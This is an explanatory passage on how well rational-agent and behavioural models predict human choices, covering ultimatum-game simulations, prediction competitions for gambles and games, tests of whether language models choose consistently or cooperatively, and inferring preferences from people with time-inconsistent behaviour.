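Value agents never change, so they could not reproduce changes in people's behaviour between rounds. Norm agents' average demands as proposers were within the 95 percent confidence interval for people in almost every round. But each norm responder treated the first demand it saw as the most it would accept, so acceptance dropped to about half in the second round. The learning *homo economicus* did not match the human averages for demands or acceptance, though it reproduced some of the small rises and falls.

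Adding norm agents to a mixture made the demands more realistic but the replies less realistic. Groups with about 10 norm agents among 32 players did fairly well, with most of their averages within the intervals for people, but their acceptance rate did not recover after round five, whereas people's did.

Mercuur and colleagues warn against concluding that people follow norms when they propose and values when they respond, because demands and replies influence each other within a simulation. They suggest testing agents that sometimes use values and sometimes norms, which several social-agent frameworks would allow.

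### How hard was the test?

The value agents' success in the first round is weak evidence that they can predict what people do. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of two parameters, the average and the spread of the difference between agents' weights for wealth and fairness. They kept the combination that came closest to the human demands and acceptance rate, then judged the agents on the same data. With two parameters to adjust and two averages to match, the agents were unlikely to fail. The learning *homo economicus* failed even with one tuned parameter, which is more informative.

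Checking whether a model's result lies inside a confidence interval also has the drawback that the outcome depends on the number of games. The interval for the average human demand ran from 547 to 576. With four times as many games, it would be about half as wide, and a model that passes now could fail even though its predictions were no worse.

Mercuur and colleagues propose a better test. Researchers could use surveys to measure how much people value wealth and fairness, and interviews to estimate how many follow norms, then put these figures into the simulation before looking at the games. Scott Moss and Bruce Edmonds call this kind of check cross-validation, though statisticians use the term for repeatedly fitting a model to part of a data set and testing it on the rest.

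The comparison is also weak evidence about whether people maximise utility. The value agent chooses the option that maximises a utility function that includes fairness, so it is a rational agent, while the selfish agent it was compared with does not maximise utility. The result is evidence against selfishness, which decades of ultimatum games had already provided. The study did not include the inequity-aversion formula, which would have been a stronger competitor.

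### Predicting choices between new gambles

Psychologists and economists who study gambles have run stricter tests. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which teams could study people's choices in 210 problems and then predicted how often people would choose each gamble in 60 new ones. The organisers published the new problems and results only after the deadline.

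Each model's score is its "equivalent number of observations". A score of 20 means that researchers would have to observe about 20 people's choices before the average of those choices predicted the next person's choice better than the model does.

The winning entry scored 23.7 and combined machine learning with a behavioural theory called BEAST. A model based on BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20, with 15.2.

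In the BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools") theory, people compare the average payoffs of two gambles, but they also imagine a few possible outcomes of each and anticipate regret. Sometimes they imagine outcomes in a biased way, for instance by ignoring the probabilities or thinking only of the worst case.

Suppose someone can take €12 for certain or a 10 percent chance of €100. The gamble is worth only €10 on average. A person who ignores the probabilities will imagine winning about half the time, and may therefore choose the gamble. Prospect theory attributes the same choice to people giving small probabilities too much weight.

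When people chose between gambles without feedback, BEAST scored 15.2 and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2. The priority heuristic, which had beaten prospect theory in the comparison that Berg and Gigerenzer cited, scored only 0.6. However, this scoring penalises any rule that predicts a definite choice when people are divided, and prospect theory without random error scored only 1.0.

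In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) had far more data, with choices from 9,831 problems. They used neural networks to find the best version of each theory. For example, they trained a network to find the utility curve that best predicted people's choices under expected utility theory, allowing for random error.

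On problems not used to fit the models, the best version of expected utility predicted the majority's choice 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent for prospect theory and 84.8 percent for a neural network free to use any pattern. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Expected utility rules out this dependence, but an agent that anticipates regret would show it.

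The researchers then built a simpler model that switches between two value curves and two ways of treating probability, depending on the problem. It reached 84.2 percent. One curve treats gains and losses alike, while the other gives losses more weight, so most of the network's advantage came from matching each familiar theory to the problems where it applies.

Participants in this large online experiment were unusually likely to choose gambles that were plainly worse, perhaps because they weren't paying attention. A network trained on their choices learns this tendency and may predict more careful people badly.

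Theories designed by people did better than networks on small data sets, but Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST fell behind as the data grew. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the competition, reports that combining BEAST with machine learning predicted better than networks trained on extensive data, including in experimental settings new to the model.

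The ranking of behavioural theories depends on the test. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, revisited another group's review of 58 models, which had ranked a version of prospect theory first but left out BEAST because it requires simulation. They added BEAST and a more flexible version of it, and excluded four faulty data sets. Prospect theory still did best overall at predicting new choices by people whose earlier choices had been used to fit the model. But the flexible BEAST beat all 58 models on the two data sets made up entirely of randomly selected gambles. Plonsky has a stake in the outcome because he has worked on BEAST for years, but the finding that hand-picked problems can favour a theory is relevant to comparisons of any theories.

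### Predicting choices in games

The plain rational model does much worse when people have to anticipate one another. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games. Each player had two options and got no feedback between games.

The rational prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best response to the other's. The researchers measured each model's improvement over random prediction as a percentage of a neural network's improvement. Nash equilibrium scored 24 percent.

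A behavioural model scored 82 percent. It assumes that players avoid risk, make random errors and take only one step of reasoning about the other player. The model keeps much of the rational framework, because players still choose options with higher expected utility more often, but it drops the assumptions that they predict one another correctly and always choose the best response.

The score rose to 97 percent when a network set the amount of error and depth of reasoning separately for each game. People made more errors in games with awkward trade-offs or widely varying payoffs. In a second experiment with 500 new games, participants took longer and felt less sure of their choices in the games that the researchers' measure classed as complex.

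The table compares the main results. The scores use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Rational model | Behavioural theory | Machine learning alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition on gambles (equivalent observations) | Not reported | 22.7 | 15.2 | 23.7 |
| 9,831 gambling problems (majority choice predicted) | 81.4% | 82.3% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
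| 2,416 games (share of the network's improvement) | 24% | 82% | 100% by definition | 97% |

### How predictable is one person?

These scores are for predicting the proportion of people who choose each option, and each person's choices are harder to predict. When Peterson and colleagues adapted their switching model to each participant, its average squared error was 0.058, about 8 percent lower than prospect theory's 0.063.

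People's choices are hard to predict partly because people don't choose consistently. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) found that models of choice between described gambles matched participants' choices more closely than participants' own repeated choices matched each other. The models also predicted poorly when applied from one session to another with the same people. Hardly any of 16 influential models predicted the overall pattern of these choices better than simple expected utility did.

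A designer who wants to predict individuals should measure how often people give the same answer twice. If someone repeats 80 percent of their choices a week later, a model that correctly predicts 78 percent of the later choices is close to the best possible from the earlier choices alone.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model from Meta, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They gave the model each experiment as a written transcript, and it learned to predict the participant's next choice.

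Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64 percent to the choices made by participants left out of its training data, compared with about 57 percent for models that psychologists had designed for each task. These are geometric averages calculated from the published scores. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, added an option or switched to a new kind of task.

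Binz and colleagues first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition but softened that claim in the published version. Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is moving away from that goal, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur predicts behaviour very well but questions whether this makes it a theory of how the mind works.

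Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced an experiment's instructions with an order to always give the same letter. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. Since its input includes a participant's earlier choices, it can do well by continuing a pattern without using the description of the task. This weakness matters most to anyone who wants to predict how people would respond if the task changed.

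Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular people. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

On a standard social survey, participants repeated about 81 percent of their own answers, while the simulations matched about 69 percent. The researchers therefore described the simulations as 85 percent as accurate as the participants. Simulations given only a person's demographic details scored about 71 percent on this scale. In economic games such as the dictator game, the interview-based simulations scored 66 percent, so they predicted what people did with money less accurately than what they said in surveys.

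A model's accuracy can be misleading. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with "digital twins", simulations of real people based on their detailed earlier answers. The twins were about 75 percent accurate, but so were simulations that used only demographic details. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts was only about 0.2.

A small example shows how both figures can be true. If most people answer 3 or 4 on a five-point scale, a simulation that always answers 3 is within one point for most of them, but it gives the same answer for an enthusiast and a sceptic. The detailed personal information improved the correlation, so the twins captured a little about how individuals differ.

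### What happens when the rules change?

Governments and companies often want to predict how people would behave under a rule that doesn't exist yet. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to this, because the patterns change when people adapt to new policies. A model therefore needs to represent whatever stays the same when the policy changes.

Mercuur and colleagues' value agents would predict people poorly in two variants of the ultimatum game. A value proposer balances its own wealth against fairness without considering whether the responder will refuse. It would therefore still keep about 56 percent in a dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse and students usually keep much more. If nine value proposers competed for one responder, the responder would get about half, whereas human responders get nearly everything, as the inequity-aversion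 formula predicts.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested how well models fitted to one group's valuations of gambles predicted another group's. Machine learning was usually slightly better than expected utility and prospect theory when the data for fitting and testing came from the same group, but the economic models were more reliable across groups. The paper divided each model's error on the new group by the lowest error any of its methods could achieve there. This ratio was mostly between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, while for one machine-learning method it reached 6.42.

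The difference nearly vanished when all the groups had valued the same gambles. Machine learning had more trouble with unfamiliar gambles than with unfamiliar people, which suggests it may do poorly on new policies.

In a game tested by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001), two players each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and whoever claimed less also gets a bonus from the other player. Goeree and Holt set this bonus at either 5 or 180 cents. Each player can gain by claiming slightly less than the other, so players who are rational, and know that the other is too, both claim 180 cents whichever bonus is used.

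With a bonus of 180 cents, nearly 80 percent of people claimed 180. With a bonus of 5 cents, about the same proportion claimed 300. Noisy choice can explain the difference, because people make a mistake more often when they lose less by it. If the other player claims 180, someone who claims 300 instead of 180 loses only 5 cents under the small bonus but 180 cents under the large one. The rational model's equilibrium prediction is 180 for both bonuses, so we could not have used it to tell that the model would be right for the large bonus and badly wrong for the small one.

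Utility models can also predict well. Before San Francisco's BART railway opened in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and colleagues studied how commuters already travelled. They fitted the noisy-choice formula with utilities that depended on time, cost and other factors, and predicted that 6.3 percent of commuters would use the new trains. The official forecast was 15 percent, and the actual figure was 6.2 percent. McFadden later said they had been lucky to come so close. Still, people's dislike of long and expensive journeys stayed much the same when the railway opened, so a model based on it could be used to predict demand for a new option.

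Language models have had some success at predicting the effects of a change. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, in which researchers showed people different messages or scenarios. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, although it tended to overestimate their size. The experiments measured immediate reactions to something participants read, whereas people responding to a new tax or benefit have time to learn and to influence one another.

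Leibo and colleagues propose using a language model to generate specific people in specific circumstances from a planned rule, simulating their interactions under the rule, and adding up the results. They present this as a method for building models and don't test its forecasts against a real rule change.

### Where the plain rational model does well

Competitive markets are the best-known case. Suppose four buyers value an item at €10, €8, €6 and €4, and four sellers have costs of €3, €5, €7 and €9. If everyone maximises their own profit and nobody can influence the price, two items change hands at a price between €6 and €7. A lower price would attract a third buyer, and a higher one would attract a third seller.

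Vernon Smith ran markets of this kind with students, starting in the 1950s. Each student knew only their own value or cost and could call out offers. Prices usually moved close to the predicted level within a few trading periods, even with a small number of traders.

Efficient markets may not depend on rational traders. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random offers, limited only by a rule against trading at a loss. These programs still captured about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade. A rational model can therefore predict a market's efficiency even if nobody in it optimises, because the trading rules produce much of that efficiency.

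The rational-agent model is less reliable in markets for assets that people can resell. Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams (1988) let participants trade a share that paid dividends for 15 periods, and told everyone what the average dividend would be. The share's value fell as fewer dividends remained, yet prices often rose far above it and then crashed. These bubbles shrank when the same people traded again, and groups that had been through two such markets traded close to the rational price.

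## Do language-model agents choose like rational agents or like people?

Researchers can give a language model the same budgets, gambles and offers as a human participant without asking it to imitate anyone. Recent models choose much like a rational agent when a task states the probabilities and payoffs. In tests of judgement, they often make mistakes that neither a rational agent nor a typical person would make. In games about fairness and cooperation, their choices depend largely on which company built the model and when. Researchers disagree about whether consistent choices show that a model has preferences.

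### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the strongest claim that language models have consistent preferences. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They put each question in both orders and pooled the answers. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices, using a formula that allows for noise:

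$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility from one answer to the next, and Φ uses the bell curve to convert the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84 percent of the time.

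The formula fitted larger models better. Random choices would produce cyclic preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 percent. Their utilities for gambles also came closer to the expected utility of the possible results than smaller models' did. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

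The method treats one kind of inconsistency as indifference. The researchers present each pair of outcomes in both orders and pool the answers, so a model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome half the time and appears to have no preference.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. The researchers fitted a curve, *U* = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, to GPT-4o's choices, where *U* is utility and *N* is the number of lives in a given country. From this they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. A logarithmic curve turns modest gaps in utility into large ratios. If two countries have the same *a*, a gap of 2.3*a* corresponds to a ratio of ten, and twice that gap to a ratio of 100. The questions also did not let GPT-4o answer that the lives counted equally.

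### Do the rankings motivate anything?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used to fit them, so the original finding holds for later models from several companies.

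Another experiment tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. It was told that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of its own ranking. Other language models judged the pieces without seeing the incentive. Excluding ties, pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of comparisons (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is not significantly better than chance.

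The models could do better work. Adding a passage that stressed the importance of doing well produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2 percent of the time. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, the piece won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with one written for no cause.

The models worked no harder for a good outcome than for none. Many of the outcomes offered were numbers of lives saved, and an agent that wants to save lives everywhere might do its best for any of them, but it should still work harder than when nothing is offered. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The rankings seem to describe what a model picks when asked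 to choose, and they are much less informative about what it will put effort into.

### Budgets and gambles

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a budget experiment to test whether GPT-3.5 chose consistently. They gave it sets of 25 decisions like those in Choi and colleagues' study of household wealth. In each decision, the model divided 100 points between two goods, whose prices changed between decisions. The goods in each set were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

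Chen and colleagues scored each set of choices by how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. Suppose A costs 1 point and B costs 2, and someone with 100 points buys 20 of A and 40 of B. The prices then swap, and with another 100 points they buy 40 of A and 20 of B. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 80 points, so each purchase implies a preference that the other contradicts. The contradiction disappears when the budgets shrink to 80 points, so the score is 0.8. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1.

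GPT-3.5 averaged between 0.997 and 0.999, depending on the goods, while Americans who faced the same version of the task averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The test was not trivially easy, since 99.9 percent of simulated participants who chose at random contradicted themselves. (The instructions did tell GPT-3.5 to act as "a human decision maker", so the test was not entirely free of a persona.)

The model's consistency depended on how the choice was presented. When the researchers wrote prices as points per unit instead of units per point, every bundle cost the same as before, but the average scores fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When they offered 11 fixed bundles instead of a free choice, the scores fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format GPT-3.5 relied on common phrases from its training text, such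 as "50-50 split".

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of newer language models on the four axioms that together imply expected utility, including completeness and transitivity. The models satisfied the axioms more often when they wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering.

The detailed results come from one small model, Qwen-3-4B. With thinking on, it took a gamble almost exactly when the average payoff exceeded the sure payment. Unlike many people, it weighted probabilities nearly as stated and showed little aversion to losses. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as people often do. When a prompt told it to feel fear, it turned down nearly every gamble, and when told to feel anger, it took more gambles that were worth less on average than the sure payment.

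The effects of other personas vary. Chen and colleagues found that giving GPT-3.5 an age, sex or level of education left its score unchanged, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an expert, such as an economist, substantially reduced its consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that the results depend on the prompt, the model and its version.

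### Do their beliefs fit together?

A model can also contradict itself about facts. Suppose maintenance records imply a 30 percent chance that a machine has a fault. A faulty machine breaks down 80 percent of the time and a sound one 10 percent. The overall chance of a breakdown is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31 percent. A model that gives those three figures, but answers 40 percent when asked directly about a breakdown, violates the law of total probability:

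$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on 1,590 questions that required them to infer the hidden condition, *z*, from records in the prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average discrepancies of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about two and three percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent. The discrepancy in the breakdown example is about 0.4.

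Almost all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. They would therefore avoid the Dutch book that works against someone who gives rain and no rain a 60 percent chance each. A bookmaker could still profit from the remaining discrepancies by combining a bet on the breakdown with bets that depend on whether there is a fault. A two-point discrepancy would guarantee a profit of two cents on a ticket that pays €1.

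Models' less consistent answers also tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A user could therefore spot unreliable answers by checking their consistency, without knowing the correct ones. Longer reasoning did not make models more consistent. The most consistent used 400 to 500 tokens (fragments of words) per answer, while three less consistent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

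*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) used a simpler test, asking a model the same question many times. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the same position every time on 71 to 94 percent of questions. The measure mostly detects obvious contradictions, so subtler ones may be more common. Models trained further on narrow material, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves much more. The two worst also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics, so the training may have damaged them more generally, but most of the others showed no such loss.

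These results suggest that the best models' stated beliefs are close to a rational agent's on calculations of this type. The results do not extend to beliefs tied to identity or culture, which are involved in the conflicts Dignum had in mind.

### Mistakes people don't make

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve puzzles, ten times each, that psychologists had designed to expose errors in human reasoning. GPT-4 did best, with correct answers and sound reasoning 69 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake in 22 percent of its answers, more often than any other model, but made different mistakes in another 44 percent. Models also answered the same puzzle differently from one attempt to the next.

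One puzzle was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. People tend to think that switching makes no difference, although it doubles the chance of winning. In Llama 2 7B's answer, the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, but the final conclusion was that the choice didn't matter.

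These models are now old, and later ones rarely make such blatant errors on famous puzzles, so less familiar decisions are a better test of whether they have human biases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 30 management decisions. Each decision had two versions that differed only in a detail that would not change a rational agent's answer, such as an arbitrary number or a description in terms of losses instead of gains.

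Of the six biases in the study, the models showed only anchoring in the human direction, and the effect was large. Four others were reversed in every model. For example, people tend to put more money into a failing project if they chose it themselves, while the models tended to put in less. The reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. The sixth bias, judging events by how easily examples come to mind, was absent. Each bias was tested with just five decisions, so the results are limited evidence about any one of them.

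Thinking did not make GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the irrelevant details, which shifted its answers by an average of 24 percent of the scale without thinking and 30 percent with it. The difference could be due to chance. Part of each figure is also random variation, because Kraishan ignored the direction of the shifts when averaging them. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five decisions, although this too could be due to chance.

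Kraishan's result seems to contradict Tak and colleagues' finding that thinking makes models more rational, but the two studies used different tasks. A model that writes out its reasoning can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated odds, but no calculation gives the right amount to invest in a failing project. The models in Kraishan's study also did not think for long. Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620 tokens, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 regardless of the limit Kraishan set.

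### Fairness and cooperation

Consistency does not determine how generous an agent is. When GPT-3.5 divided money between itself and a stranger in Chen and colleagues' budget experiment, its choices implied a weight of 0.512 on its own payoff and 0.488 on the stranger's. The human participants' choices implied a weight of 0.735 on their own payoff.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the money, compared with an average of 40 percent for people, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

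There is less evidence about refusals. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes measuring them with the inequity-aversion formula. A model plays the ultimatum game 100 times for each of several sums from 2 to 10, and the researchers estimate α, its dislike of getting less than the other player, from the lowest offer it accepts more than half the time. The estimate is coarse because all offers are whole numbers. A model that refuses 2 out of 10 but accepts 3 could have any α between about 0.33 and 0.75.

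The effect of reasoning on willingness to punish varies between model families. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models were less willing to punish than those without reasoning. In the ultimatum game, where a player punishes by refusing an offer, DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models punished more.

A language model's refusal also means something different from a person's, because a model that turns down €2 gives up nothing it could have spent. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) adds that a machine's refusal lacks social meaning because it does not enforce a norm.

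The differences between models were largest in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 48.4 percent and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play only once.

Behaviour differed even more in the last of the ten rounds, when nobody can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time, whereas people typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth, as an agent that cares only about its own payoff might.

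Newer versions were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. A company that replaces one model with its successor may therefore get an agent that treats business partners quite differently.

Affonso's exact figures should be read with some caution, because the most advanced models played each fixed opponent only once per game and the trial counts reported for the study's two parts add up to more than the stated total. Smaller models also played one another, while the most advanced ones faced only simple programs. But this difference in opponents can't explain the widest gap, which is between Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated 93 percent of the time after an opponent cooperated, and GPT-5 Nano, which did so 2 percent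 of the time.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Several experiments from 2025 suggested that reasoning makes language models choose more like rational agents. In public-goods games, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that ordinary models hardly ever kept their money while others contributed, whereas reasoning models did so much more often. Their reasoning may have led them to keep the money because that pays better.

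Reasoning models can work out when cooperation is in their own interest. In the harmony game, cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does, so selfish and generous agents should both cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 almost always cooperated, while models without reasoning often did not. Some apparent generosity in models without reasoning may therefore come from misunderstanding the payoffs, just as some human contributions to public goods come from confusion.

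Affonso's data do not show the same effect of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 to 40 percent of the time with or without thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 percent of the time with thinking and 28.5 percent without. Reasoning probably helps a model pursue whatever goal its training and instructions suggest, which is not necessarily to maximize its own payoff.

### Agents that shop and bargain for users

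When a model buys or sells for someone, its mistakes cost that person money. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes a 2025 study of negotiations between language-model agents in consumer markets. The agents differed greatly in skill and sometimes overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) draws on the same line of work to argue that markets of such agents need rules for allocating goods, because bargaining alone can produce very lopsided results.

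What an agent buys for a user can also depend on which model it runs on. Affonso cites an experiment by Allouah and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire, a fitness tracker, in 45 percent of its purchases, while GPT-5.1 chose it in 6 percent. Two rational agents buying for the same customer with the same information should differ much less.

An agent that shops for someone also needs a consistent estimate of what that person wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a described person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. So models that rank outcomes consistently by their own preferences can still be inconsistent when they put numbers on someone else's.

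### Where do the choices come from?

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and imitating that text explains some of their behaviour. It can account for anchoring and for their attraction to equal splits. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have utilities more similar to one another's, and suggest this is because their training texts overlap. But imitation alone would not make models more consistent than the people who wrote the text, or reverse a common human bias.

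Developers then train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. This could explain why models that learned from similar text differ so much in cooperation, since each company collects ratings and writes guidelines in its own way. It can also create biases. Affonso cites Cheung and colleagues, who found that training on ratings amplified omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. The bias reached 45 percentage points in the models, compared with 5 in people.

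Reasoning models usually receive further training on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. This fits their success with stated odds and the harmony game, where the best choice can also be calculated. The training would not necessarily help with anchoring in business judgements, which rarely have an answer to check.

These explanations can all be partly right. Comparing finished products can't separate them, because companies change several things at once. A better test would give the same budgets, vignettes and games to one model after each stage of its training.

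A prompt's wording and the persona it assigns affect what it means to say that a model has preferences. In their survey of rationality in AI, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models look irrational partly because researchers judge them by standards that differ from their training goals. A model learns to produce a suitable answer to a particular prompt, and what counts as suitable depends on the wording and persona. Affonso cites evidence that models' cooperation varies with linguistic and cultural context.

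People's choices also depend on wording, and economists still speak of people's preferences. Models differ from people in degree, and it is safest to describe a model's preferences together with the conditions of the test. A researcher can check the claim that GPT-3.5 prefers equal shares when prices appear as units per point. The claim that GPT-3.5 values fairness is harder to support because it also covers other wordings and tasks, and the model's choices became much less consistent when Chen and colleagues changed only how the prices were expressed.

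## How can a machine learn what people want when they are not rational?

An agent that acts for someone has to know what that person wants, but few people could write this down in enough detail for a program. Engineers therefore use preference inference, which means working out what someone wants from what they choose or say. When the evidence is a series of actions, such as the turns a driver makes, computer scientists call the method inverse reinforcement learning.

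People who want different things can act the same way. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who knows that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the first explanation is more likely.

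Bayes' rule shows where this knowledge enters the calculation:

$$P(U \mid c) \propto P(c \mid U)\, P(U)$$

*P*(*U*) is how plausible the utilities *U* were before the observer saw the choice *c*. *P*(*c* | *U*) is the chance that someone with those utilities would make that choice, so calculating it requires a model of how people choose. Most programs assume noisily rational choice, which treats every departure from the best option as a random slip, but many human mistakes consistently go in the same direction.

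### A preference that reverses

Suppose Alice sets out for a vegetarian café eight minutes away and will pass a doughnut shop after five. Lunch at the café is worth 8 to her and a doughnut is worth 5, but she values a reward *R* that is *D* minutes away at:

$$V = \frac{R}{1 + D}$$

When she sets out, the doughnut is worth 5/6, or 0.83, and the café is worth 8/9, or 0.89, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the café, still three minutes away, is worth 8/4 = 2, so she goes in. The two are equally attractive when she is four minutes from the doughnuts, and after that she prefers the doughnut.

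Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. A rational agent can also be impatient, but if it discounts the future at a constant rate, adding the same delay to both rewards reduces their values by the same proportion, so their order never changes.

An observer who assumes that Alice is rational and sees only where she eats will conclude that she prefers doughnuts. If she asks in the morning for her lunch to be arranged, an assistant that makes the same inference will order doughnuts, even though she would choose the café at that moment.

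### Inferring tastes, beliefs and temptation together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that allows for such reversals. It models many possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how steeply they discount the future and how often they act at random. They also differ in whether they foresee that they will be tempted ("sophisticated") or not ("naive"). The program calculates how likely each one would be to take the observed route, then applies Bayes' rule.

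On one map, a walker passes up a nearby doughnut shop and heads for the café, but turns into a farther branch of the same shop just before reaching the café. Someone who had wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to the closer branch. If the walker knows the area, the program infers either that they act very erratically or that they prefer the café and did not foresee the temptation.

On another map, the walker reaches the café by a long detour that avoids the doughnuts. A sophisticated person might do this, but so might someone who wanted to eat at a noodle shop on the way and didn't know it was closed. The program assigns a probability to each explanation.

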